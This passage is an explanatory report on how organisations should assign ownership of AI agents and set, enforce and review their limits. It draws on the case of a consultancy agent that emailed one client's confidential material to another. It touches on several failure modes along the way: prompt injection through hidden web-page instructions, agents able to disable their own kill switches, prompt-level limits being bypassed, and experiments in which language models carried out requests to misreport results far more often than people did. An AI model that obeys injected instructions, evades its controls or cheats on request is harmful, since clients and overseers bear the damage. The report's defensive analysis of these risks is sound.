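A more serious worry is that executives could escape responsibility by staying ignorant. The test would allow this if people used it only to blame someone after a failure, but its main use is earlier, when an organisation assigns roles. Anyone who has authority over a limit but doesn't understand it should either learn enough to judge it or pass the authority to someone who can.

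### The test at the consultancy

The table applies the test to the agent's access to client files and its ability to send email, as things stood on the day of the leak.

| Person | Knowledge | Authority | Means to watch | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing partner | Knew the firm's duties, but not what the agent could open | Yes | Received no reports | Yes, by giving an order |
| Practice lead | Knew what clients expected, but not the permissions | Could have required approval of emails, but needed IT to change access | Received no logs or copies of emails | Could tell her team to stop using the agent |
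| IT team | Knew the permissions, but not the promises to clients | Controlled the settings, but had no instructions on client files | Could read logs, but not judge a report | Yes |
| Security lead | Knew the rules on client data, but perhaps not about the mail tool | Could object to the agent's access | Could ask IT for logs | Only through IT |
| Analyst | Did not know about the access or that the agent might send the draft | No | Saw only her own task and its result | Could stop giving it tasks, but had no warning of the email |

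Nobody passed, and the analyst was the furthest from passing. If the firm responded by making whoever gives an agent a task responsible for everything it does, the people who could narrow the agent's access would have less reason to do so, because the analyst would be blamed for the next leak.

The analyst can fairly be held responsible for how she words a task. If an approval checkpoint shows her each draft, and she has the time and authority to reject it, she can also be held responsible for checking it.

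The practice lead is the best candidate for accountable owner because IT can easily give her what she lacks: a one-page list of the agent's permissions, copies of its outgoing mail, and a switch that disconnects it. The IT team already controls the settings, but to be the owner it would have to learn what the firm has promised each client, which takes much longer than reading a page of permissions.

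A practice lead shouldn't own every limit, though. The rule that keeps clients' files separate protects the clients of every practice, so one practice lead should not be able to relax it to get a report faster. The security lead should own that rule for the whole firm, and practice leads should be free to make their own agents' limits stricter. This matches IMDA's division of responsibilities, in which security teams set the baseline.

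### A central AI office or line managers?

Some organisations prefer to put agents under a central office. IDC's *The Chief AI Officer* (2026), a Microsoft-sponsored paper, describes companies moving towards centralised oversight and common operating standards as agents spread. A central office can see that two departments have built the same agent, or that one department's agent passes data to another's. It can also employ specialists whom a single practice could not keep busy. Frontier Enterprise reports that 70% of executives in IBM's survey said teams across the business were deploying technology faster than IT could track.

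The main drawback of a central office is its distance from the work. It may know that an agent can email clients, but not that one client is in a dispute with the firm and should hear only from a partner. Central approval can also be slow, and some employees get round slow approvals by using unauthorised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations*.

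Line managers know the clients and deadlines, but a manager judged on output has a reason to loosen limits. If ten managers each set their own rules on confidential files, some of the rules will probably be poor.

The better arrangement is for a central office to own whatever has to be the same across the organisation, such as minimum limits, the list of agents and the tools for controlling them. The manager owns each agent's purpose and the limits specific to its work. In a firm of 200 people, the central office might be the security lead and one IT colleague for a day a week.

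However an organisation divides responsibility for an agent's limits, people have to know who holds it. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team made decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members and 57% of senior managers and professionals below the top level. The question covered AI decisions in general, but the answers suggest that staff may be confident about who decides when executives are not.

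### One owner or several?

The usual argument for shared ownership is that no individual understands the whole system, since the practice lead can't assess a model update and the IT team can't assess a policy argument. Shelley McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, argues in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* that accountability for AI requires "a broad, shared responsibility from the start", with the makers and users of agents each doing their part.

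Sharing works well for tasks, but less well for answering to a client or deciding under pressure. If three people jointly own an agent that starts behaving oddly on a Friday evening, each may reasonably assume that another is dealing with it. Baron (2026) warns in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a survey report for the Cloud Security Alliance, that unclear ownership can delay decisions and complicate the repair when an agent exposes data. The survey did not measure such delays.

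An organisation can have one accountable owner and still give other people responsibilities that come with their roles. The practice lead answers for the agent, IT answers to her for its settings, and the analyst answers to her for the checks. The owner also needs a deputy with the same powers for times when she can't be reached.

More people should be able to stop an agent than to loosen its limits. A needless stop might delay the consultancy's work by an afternoon, but the consultancy can't take back a confidential passage once a client has read it. An analyst who sees something wrong should be able to pause the agent without asking permission, but only the owner should be able to restart it.

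### Separating those who run an agent from those who check it

Many large companies, especially banks, separate these jobs through the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The people who do the work and manage its risks form the first line. Specialists in risk, security or compliance form the second, and they advise and monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, form the third. They examine the work of the other two lines and report to the board.

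PwC's arrangement partly fits this model. The use case owner, the AI Factory and the users run the application, while the Technology Risk team advises from outside. But the AI Factory monitors the agents it built. It knows better than anyone what to look for, but it has an interest in finding that its product works.

The argument for separation is that people doing the work can have an incentive to loosen the agent's limits. A practice lead with a report due tomorrow may be tempted to switch off the approval checkpoint for that one report. She is less likely to do it if the change automatically notifies a colleague who has no stake in the deadline. However, staff may check less carefully if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, and a checker who doesn't understand the work may only confirm that the forms are complete.

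The consultancy is too small for an internal audit department, but it can separate the roles. The practice lead would run the agent, and the security lead would review changes to its permissions and report problems directly to the managing partner. Because the security lead would own the rule on client files, someone else would have to check that rule, perhaps a partner from another practice or an outside auditor once a year.

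### Do agents need new management approaches?

Naming an owner and separating those who check work from those who do it are old management methods. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked an international panel of academics and practitioners whether "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches". Of the panel, 69% agreed or strongly agreed, and 25% disagreed.

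Those who agreed mostly pointed to how agents differ from earlier software and from people. Jai Ganesh of Harman International argued that traditional methods suit predictable systems, whereas an agent needs a defined role, permitted decisions and thresholds for escalation. MIT Sloan Management Review notes that human workers have these too, but they are mostly implicit and depend on judgement. McKinley observed that existing workflows were not built for the speed and scale of AI, so organisations need to redesign them so that they can trace decisions and intervene. Franziska Weindauer of TÜV AI.Lab said that oversight has to continue as long as the system is in use, so completing a checklist once is not enough.

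On the other side, Ben Dias of IAG pointed out that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict or control. They stay accountable by setting boundaries, watching outcomes and monitoring where appropriate. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai noted that society already governs fast, complex and opaque systems, such as nuclear power, algorithmic trading and aviation. He thinks calls for new models are often a way to avoid naming one accountable person. UNICEF's Steven Vosloo objected that software can't be accountable and only the people who make and deploy it can be.

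Part of the disagreement comes from the statement's wording. It refers to holding the AI accountable, so a panellist could reject it for that reason and still want managers to change what they do.

Dias is right that unpredictability does not prevent a manager from being accountable. But his comparison of an agent with a team member is incomplete. The practice lead would not need to tell a new analyst to keep one client's file out of another's report, whereas somebody has to build that rule into an agent's access. Shah's examples also support the opposing view, because nuclear power and aviation developed their own licences, specialised training and detailed procedures. The consultancy can keep its ordinary chain of command, but it will have to write down much that it used to leave to common sense.

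### Registers and identities

A named owner is of little use if nobody can find out which agents exist. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts, nearly all of whom agreed that an organisation must begin with a register of its agents. The register should show who owns each agent, where it runs and whether it is active. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in this conclusion, though it's hard to see how a firm could manage agents it hasn't listed.

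Their interviewees also wanted each agent to have an "agent card" recording details such as its owner and developer, the tools and other agents it interacts with, how autonomous it is, and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. Elsayed and Jones suggest that software should fill in the cards from the agent's actual settings. Cards filled in by hand may become outdated when those settings change.

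Besides a register of agents, an organisation needs logs that show which agent took each action. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity, issued and tracked by a central system and tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Any chain of supervising agents has to end with a person or a department, because an agent cannot be accountable to a client.

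Listing a department as the owner is a useful fallback when people leave, but a department is too vague to be the only owner listed. If the practice lead resigns, the consultancy should suspend her agents until a successor has read their cards and accepted them.

Current practice falls well short of this. In Baron's survey, only 36% of respondents said their organisation gave agents dedicated identities, while 43% reported shared service accounts and 31% said agents ran under a human user's identity. Respondents could give more than one answer. Only 32% could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. If the consultancy's agent had used the analyst's account, the mail log would have listed the analyst as the sender of the report.

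An agent that uses its creator's identity can also give other people the creator's access. A healthcare professional told Elsayed and Jones how a colleague with access to patient records could create an agent and share it with someone without that access, who could then get the records through the agent. A consultancy partner who is allowed to open every client's file could expose those files in the same way by sharing a research agent with his team.

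Few organisations seem ready to fix this quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations lack policies for creating AI identities. According to Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, only 10% of chief information officers can describe the core governance information for every agent in production when asked.

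### Agents that staff start themselves

Employees can now set up agents without telling anyone. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) examines a popular example. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, released in November 2025, that people can instruct through chat applications such as Slack and WhatsApp.

Suppose the analyst installs OpenClaw on her work laptop to help her find references. By default the agent has her account's privileges, so it can open any file she can. It may send the contents of those files to an outside model provider without her noticing. If she connects it to a Slack channel she shares with a contractor, it may also accept the contractor's instructions. Its logs go to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so they could disappear before anyone looks for them.

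In practice the analyst would own this agent. She could change its settings and usually close the program, but she probably wouldn't understand the risks, and the firm never gave her the authority to accept them. The security lead might have both the knowledge and the authority, but she can't protect client files from an agent she doesn't know about.

IMDA recommends running OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud system, with its own accounts and only the access it needs. Safety controls such as the logs and the kill switch should sit in a separate system that the agent can't reach, because an agent that can disable its own kill switch "is not contained". IMDA also advises organisations to train staff in what such agents can do and when a person must approve their actions. Training an analyst to be careful is not enough, though, because she could hardly set up these separate systems and access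 limits by herself. She would need accounts, equipment and network controls from IT.

Banning such agents is reasonable for confidential client work, but a ban is hard to enforce if the people in charge ignore it. Help Net Security reports that in a survey by the software company Ivanti, 42% of organisational leaders hid their use of AI, compared with 23% of other employees. About half of the leaders who hid it wanted a "secret advantage". These figures cover all uses of AI, not only agents.

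Quick registration would probably reveal more agents than a ban alone. MSD, for instance, uses a lightweight approval process for agents with little autonomy. The consultancy could let staff register an agent in ten minutes if the agent used only public sources, and have IT set up any agent that accessed client files.

### How many organisations have a named owner?

The best-known figure comes from Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026), which reports that 85% of IT professionals say every AI agent and workflow has an accountable owner, but only 42% say that accountability is clear. The 85% is doubtful because, in a press release on the same survey, Ivanti (2026) describes it as the share of respondents with AI policies or oversight mechanisms in place, which is a much weaker claim. The 42% appears in both documents.

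The table sets out the main surveys that bear on ownership. The Cloud Security Alliance survey listed there is a separate one from Baron's.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Who paid | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti | 1,500 IT professionals in six countries, February–March 2026 | Ivanti, which sells IT management software | 42% say that accountability for AI is clear |
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit, which sells access management for agents | 9% report no clear owner of agents' identity and access |
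| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Token Security, which sells identity security | 82% of enterprises have agents they did not know about |
| IBM | 2,000 senior technology executives, January–April 2026 | IBM, which sells AI software and services | Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers answer for AI systems they do not fully control |

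Every sponsor sells something meant to help with the problem its survey describes. Aembit also helped write the questionnaire for Baron's survey, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and Token Security helped write the other one. The respondents were reporting on their own organisations. They also worked in technology, so their answers are weak evidence of what a practice lead or a news editor would have said. Still, the findings are consistent with Gartner (2025), which reported that only 13% of the IT application leaders it surveyed strongly agreed that they had the right governance structures for agents.

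In Baron's survey, security teams were the primary owner of agents' access in 28% of organisations, development or engineering teams in 21%, IT in 19%, and specialist identity teams in 9%. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that when an agent does something unintended, 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and only 18% the business or product owner. Another 15% of respondents were unsure. Most of these organisations therefore give responsibility to technical teams, which can disconnect an agent quickly but may be unable to tell that a report contains another client's secrets.

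## How should an agent's limits be decided and written down?

An organisation should decide an agent's limits separately for each kind of action, because one agent can do some things safely alone and need supervision for others. The consultancy could correct a badly filed note in a minute, but it could not take back the email. It could have set its agent's limits in six steps:

1. List the actions the agent can take.
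2. Rate how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely it is.
3. Choose a level of autonomy for each action.
4. Set permissions that enforce that choice.
5. Have a named person accept the remaining risk.
6. Review the limits when the agent or its work changes.

Most of these steps come from IMDA, which collected practices that companies and government agencies already use. It did not test which of them prevent the most mistakes, so the procedure is recommended but unproven.

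### Listing the actions

The list should start from the agent's tools and permissions, not from its purpose. If the practice lead wrote down what she wanted the agent for, she would put "researches and drafts reports" and leave out email. An opinion piece in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, suggests listing what an agent may read, change, communicate and commit the business to. The consultancy's agent reads client files and web pages, changes drafts, and communicates with clients by email. Suppose it also saves short notes on each project to the client's folder. It might commit the firm to a purchase by clicking "I agree" on a website.

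Some actions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that can read confidential files is unlikely to leak them unless it can also send messages, and the consultancy let its agent do both. ITWeb also points out that many small refunds can add up to a large loss, so an organisation may need to limit the total as well as each action.

The list is hardest to complete for an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing because, as IMDA notes, it can take any action a person can take with a computer and browser. Confining the agent to a few approved websites makes the list manageable.

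### Rating the possible mistakes

According to IMDA, a mistake is likely to do more harm if the work tolerates little error, if the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, or if it can change data as well as read it. Mistakes become more likely when the task is complex, the agent chooses its own steps, or it reads untrusted material. For example, a web page can contain hidden instructions that the agent follows, an attack called prompt injection.

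Reversibility needs its own rating. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. In knowledge work, reversibility often depends on who has already read the work. The consultancy can delete a false source from a draft, but if a minister has quoted it in a speech, the correction may never reach everyone who heard it.

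A single average score can hide a serious risk. If a firm rates a leak as very severe, irreversible and unlikely, the average may be "medium", the same as for a common but trivial error. It is safer to require approval for any action where a mistake would be severe and irreversible, however unlikely that mistake seems.

The firm can estimate likelihood by running the agent on past work and counting the errors. Even if the agent drafts 300 emails without a serious error, the true error rate could still be about 1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The estimate depends on how much autonomy the agent has, which the firm has not yet decided. One solution is to rate each action as though nobody would check it, and then rate it again with the proposed limits in place.

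### Choosing a level of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent, tools and request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the research proceeds | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|---|
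| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. | Everything. The agent acts only when the user asks or approves. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, with the user keeping the data analysis. | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the user which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable. | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over. |
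| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources, data and format. It asks only for logins, help when it is stuck, or consent to specified actions. | The user can approve or reject those actions. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone. | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can do a simple task on its own. A better model is therefore not in itself a reason to remove an approval checkpoint.

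They consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that requires expertise, and level 4 to work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, though it can be justified in a closed test environment or where a person's involvement would make the result worse. Levels 1 and 2 also let people practise skills they need to keep. At level 4, a disengaged user may approve actions without much thought, so a checkpoint may give less protection.

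The consultancy's agent sent its email at level 5 or beyond, because the analyst did not know there was anything to stop. But the firm can choose different levels for different actions. CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that the technology company Tencent describes in IMDA's framework, reads files without asking but needs approval to modify them, and by default that approval lasts for only one session. The consultancy could similarly let its agent search alone, write drafts with the analyst at level 2, and send emails only at level 4. A colleague who knows the client may be a better approver than the person who set the task.

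A level number is not enough for a written limit, because several scales are in use. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating agents that organisations build themselves, adopts the scale by Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead uses levels A0 to A4, and an agent at A3 carries out consequential actions by itself within set bounds. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes another scale, on which the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user. An IT team told to build "a level 3 agent" could reasonably build the wrong thing, whereas "the agent must wait for the practice lead's approval before it emails a client" is hard to misread.

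### Tiers at Dayos and MSD

Two companies have turned ratings like these into tiers. IMDA published the companies' own accounts in its framework, and neither account includes error rates.

Dayos, a company that sells automation software, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launching it, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

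| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the person who made it. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve. |
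| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. People do the work. |

Dayos reports that the agent replaced its previous ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. That saving doesn't show whether the tiers are in the right place. The percentages are shares of tickets rather than of risk, so most of the possible damage may lie in the 10% that the agent never touches.

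A knowledge organisation could not copy these tiers unchanged. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, presumably because IT can withdraw access later. But if the consultancy's agent gave an analyst access to another client's file, she would remember what she had read even after losing access.

The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent may do, what data it can use and how closely people oversee it. These levels are different from the five that Feng and colleagues describe. An agent's level at MSD determines how much scrutiny it gets before anyone can use it, whereas Dayos's tiers determine what an agent may do. Agents at lower levels go through a light process, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels need a technical design review, with testing where appropriate. MSD does not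 consider monitoring enough for the highest levels, so it is building software that checks agents' actions against company policy as they run, and will not enable those levels until the software is in place.

MSD's approach saves effort in a company with many agents, because a simple research assistant does not have to wait behind a riskier one. But a single level combines an agent's action space with its autonomy, so two agents that need different limits could have the same level.

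### When is a person's review worth its cost?

The consultancy can compare the cost of checking an action with the losses that checking would prevent. Suppose its agent sends 1,000 emails to clients each year, and 1% contain a serious error, each costing the firm €5,000. The expected loss is 10 × €5,000, or €50,000 a year. If a colleague whose time costs €100 an hour spends five minutes on each email, the review costs €8,333 a year. It pays for itself if it catches more than about 17% of the errors (8,333 ÷ 50,000), but this calculation does not show whether reviewers catch that many.

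File notes give the opposite result. Suppose the agent saves 20,000 notes a year, and 1% contain an error that costs €2 to correct. The expected loss is 200 × €2, or €400. Reading every note for one minute would cost €33,333, more than 80 times what even a perfect reviewer would save. The agent should therefore file notes by itself. The firm could still check 200 of them a year for about €333, mainly to notice if the error rate rises.

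In general, review pays when the error rate times the cost of an error times the share of errors reviewers catch is greater than the cost of reviewing one item. If only 0.1% of emails contained a serious error, for example, the expected loss would fall to €5,000 a year, and the same review would cost more than it saved, even if it caught every error.

These invented figures leave out some of the most important losses. Suppose that one email in 10,000 also exposes a client's entire file and costs the firm €2 million. This adds €200,000 a year to the expected loss, four times the amount from all the ordinary errors. The chance of such a leak in a given year is only about 10%, so the firm could easily go five years without one and put the expected loss from leaks at zero.

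Lost trust is just as hard to price. A client who stops believing the firm's reports may not return, and nobody will record the lost work as the cost of an email. Even the €2 figure for a wrong note holds only if the error stays in the note. If the agent later uses the note in a report, the error may cost far more.

Confidentiality raises a different objection, because the second client never agreed that the firm could risk its secrets whenever checking took too much work. The consultancy should treat its promise as a fixed requirement and look for the easiest reliable way to keep it, which may not be review. If IT sets up a separate access key for each client's folder, it does the work once, and nobody has to search a thousand emails for other clients' secrets.

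### Setting permissions

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. Permissions should also expire, for example at the end of a task, and the agent should not be able to pass them on.

IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If the analyst had no right to open the second client's file, this rule would have kept her agent out of it too. The rule sets only a maximum. The managing partner may be entitled to open every file in the firm, but an agent that books his travel needs none of them.

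The rule is harder to apply when an agent works for several people with different access rights. IMDA notes that current login systems, which mostly assume a single user, handle this poorly. The safest default is to let a shared agent open only what every one of its users may open.

An organisation should test whether the permissions work. City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, had the AI firm Knovel Engineering test its internal agent. Knovel logged in through seven accounts with access to different parts of the business and gradually steered each conversation towards forbidden topics. For instance, it would use an account with access only to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The consultancy could run a similar test by logging in as an analyst and asking the agent how "other clients"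 had handled a problem.

Permissions can also be limited to one piece of work. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employees' records the agent may use and the maximum total it may pay. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those terms. The consultancy could get much of the benefit more simply by using a key that opens one client's folder and expires when the report is finished.

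### Limits in the system and limits in the prompt

The system enforces each of these permissions. If the agent's key opens only one folder, the agent cannot use it to open another, even if the model misunderstands its task or obeys a hidden instruction on a web page. A limit written in the prompt works only if the model interprets it correctly, gives it priority over other instructions and still follows it many steps later. IMDA warns that such limits may be bypassed or "forgotten", and that different users tend to define them inconsistently.

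System limits can also fail, for example if somebody issues the wrong key. But the IT team can inspect and correct a key, whereas nobody can tell from reading a prompt whether the model will always follow it.

Access rules cannot express some important limits, such as using only relevant information. Google and several Singaporean agencies tested whether an agent that helped people apply for social assistance would leave out personal details that an application did not need. In a significant number of cases, it included them. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant, or presumed that it had to use everything it had received. Permissions could not prevent this because the agent was entitled to have the information.

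An access rule can stop an agent from writing to a client who is in a dispute with the firm, but it cannot make a letter tactful. IMDA accepts that a second model may work better than fixed rules when a risk is hard to define. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore-based company, uses this method for an agent that answers security questionnaires. Another model checks whether each answer addresses the question and is supported by the evidence, and automated scores measure how well the answer fits its sources. If the agent fails after three attempts, the system stops it.

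Cyber Sierra also found that its agent relied on expired documents. The company organised its documents by version and expiry date so that the agent would receive only current ones, rather than just telling the agent to be careful. A system limit thus replaced part of what had been a matter of judgement. The consultancy could similarly use software to reject invented sources by checking that every citation matches a library record, but a person would still have to decide whether a real source supported the argument.

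That last decision is a matter of professional judgement. Software can make the agent wait until a reviewer clicks "approve", but it cannot ensure that the reviewer has thought about the decision. At the Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where customers' wealth came from, but people must validate each memo and the agents cannot decide whether to accept a customer.

### Vague goals and dishonesty

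Some limits exist only in words, so the wording of a task matters. A vague goal leaves more decisions to the agent, and it may also affect the honesty of the person who sets it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments that investigated this.

In the first study, 597 participants each saw ten rolls of a die. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could gain by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program in one of three ways: writing a rule for each number, choosing example data for the program to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half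 did, and their results were very similar.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal for the machine | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. A person who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to face what she is doing, but she can avoid this by turning a dial towards profit and letting the machine choose the method. Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

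In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about 25% of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked human agents. Loose wording therefore does not always seem to encourage cheating. The risk may be greatest when an organisation gives staff a setting or a target, such as "maximise client satisfaction", that rewards a result without specifying how the agent may achieve it.

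Language models also followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people and paid them to follow the written instructions, then gave the same instructions to language models. They repeated the comparison in a fourth study with a tax game, in which hiding income reduced a payment to the Red Cross. People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

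Warnings in the prompt reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions. An organisation would have to write such a ban for every task, which is hard at scale.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may comply much less or respond differently to warnings. The first two studies' findings on how people delegated don't depend on any language model. But those participants could gain at most 60 cents and had no client or professional reputation to lose, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often consultants would cheat.

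The experiments still suggest that an organisation can lose a safeguard by using an agent. If a partner tells a junior analyst to "find a source that supports this", she may reply that there isn't one, whereas an agent may produce something anyway. The written limits should therefore specify what the agent may not do in pursuit of its goal, and what it should do if it cannot reach the goal honestly. Köbis and colleagues advise organisations to avoid interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction. They also recommend that people always have the option not to delegate. In both the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

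### Accepting the remaining risk

No set of limits removes all risk, so IMDA advises organisations to decide whether they can tolerate what remains. The accountable owner should sign a short record of that decision. The consultancy's might look like this:

| Action | Worst plausible mistake | Can the firm undo it? | Autonomy | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | The agent follows hidden instructions on a page | Usually, if it cannot send anything | Acts alone | A list of blocked sites, and no way to upload files |
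| Read client files | It uses one client's secrets for another | Not after the report goes out | Acts alone in one folder | A key for the client named in the task |
| Save file notes | A wrong note misleads a colleague | Yes | Acts alone, and a colleague checks a sample | Permission to add notes, but not to overwrite or delete files |
| Draft reports | It invents a source | Yes, until the report goes out | Works with the analyst | A citation check by software, then the analyst's judgement |
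| Email clients | It sends something false or confidential | No | Waits for approval | The mail system holds each message until a person releases it |
| Buy or subscribe | It commits the firm to a contract | Seldom | Not allowed | No payment details, and a block on subscription pages |

Below the table, the owner should state the remaining risk in plain words, such as "About one file note in a hundred will be wrong, and nobody will read most of them." This is more useful than a rating of "low" because a colleague can disagree with it. If nobody will sign, the firm should narrow the agent's work until somebody will.

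### Reviewing the limits after a change

The record describes one agent at one time. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a review, such as a new model or tool, a change in the business or the law, and unusual behaviour or declining performance by the agent. Feng and colleagues propose a similar rule for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment changed. The consultancy can adopt the principle without such a scheme. The security lead's review of the file store became out of date as soon as IT connected the mail system. If new tools had triggered a review, she would have been asked to look again.

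An organisation can also loosen limits as evidence accumulates. Singapore's Government Technology Agency first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It used what it learned to prepare controls for a wider release. A consultancy could give an agent only published documents at first and add client files after a few months.

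IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. This distinction is sensible but easy to misapply, because a small edit to a prompt can also give the agent more autonomy. For example, changing "ask before contacting the client" to "keep the client informed" lets the agent contact the client without asking first. The firm should therefore classify a change by its effect on what the agent may do.

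### Rule debt

An agent's prompt can become a policy that no partner has approved, because people add instructions one at a time to solve immediate problems. Over a year, people at the consultancy might tell the agent to chase any client who has not replied in five days, to treat requests from ministries as urgent, and to leave out sources older than 2015. By then, the person who wrote half of these instructions may have left.

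Hydari and Muzaffar describe "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's decision rules move out of formal systems, such as approval software with permissions and audit logs, and into informal instructions to agents. The rules then have no official owner, version history or record of tests. Nobody monitors whether the agent's behaviour has drifted from them, or compares them with the organisation's written policy. The term extends "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts in software that somebody will later have to repair.

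The organisation that remains responsible for the work normally has to make the repairs, even if the agent runs on a supplier's platform. Hydari and Muzaffar propose a register of agent instructions, version control, tests, logs of the agent's behaviour, and a named owner for exceptions. The consultancy could keep the agent's standing instructions in one shared document, with a name and date beside each rule. Before a change takes effect, IT would rerun the agent on 20 old tasks and the practice lead would compare the results. She would also review the document twice a year. A rule about which files the agent may open should move into its permission settings, and a rule about how the firm treats its clients needs a partner's approval. If nobody can explain why a rule is there, she should test the agent without it before deleting it, because someone may have added it in response to an earlier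 mistake.

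## Do human overseers catch what agents get wrong?

People who supervise AI agents usually notice obvious failures, such as a program that crashes, but they miss many errors in work that looks finished. The best evidence comes from programming, where researchers can plant a known defect and count how many people find it. An approval checkpoint for the consultancy's emails would have caught only the errors that the person approving them noticed.

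*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, which found that 74% of the systems relied primarily on human evaluation.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Psychologists studied automation bias, or over-trust in a machine's output, long before language models existed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises this research, which distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. An analyst risks this error if she sends a report because the citation software raised no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. The analyst makes this error if she keeps the agent's figure for a ministry's budget when the ministry's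 own accounts, open in front of her, show a different one.

Experts are also susceptible to automation bias, which persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. A related problem, which Bainbridge described in 1983, is that automating the routine part of a job leaves a person supervising but takes away the practice she needs to step in when something goes wrong.

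Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when a coding agent keeps asking for permission and people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Unlike automation bias, which comes from trusting the machine, approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, so even someone who distrusts an agent may stop reading them after the first few dozen. Sending fewer requests would help with fatigue but would do little about excessive trust.

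### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they have two flaws.

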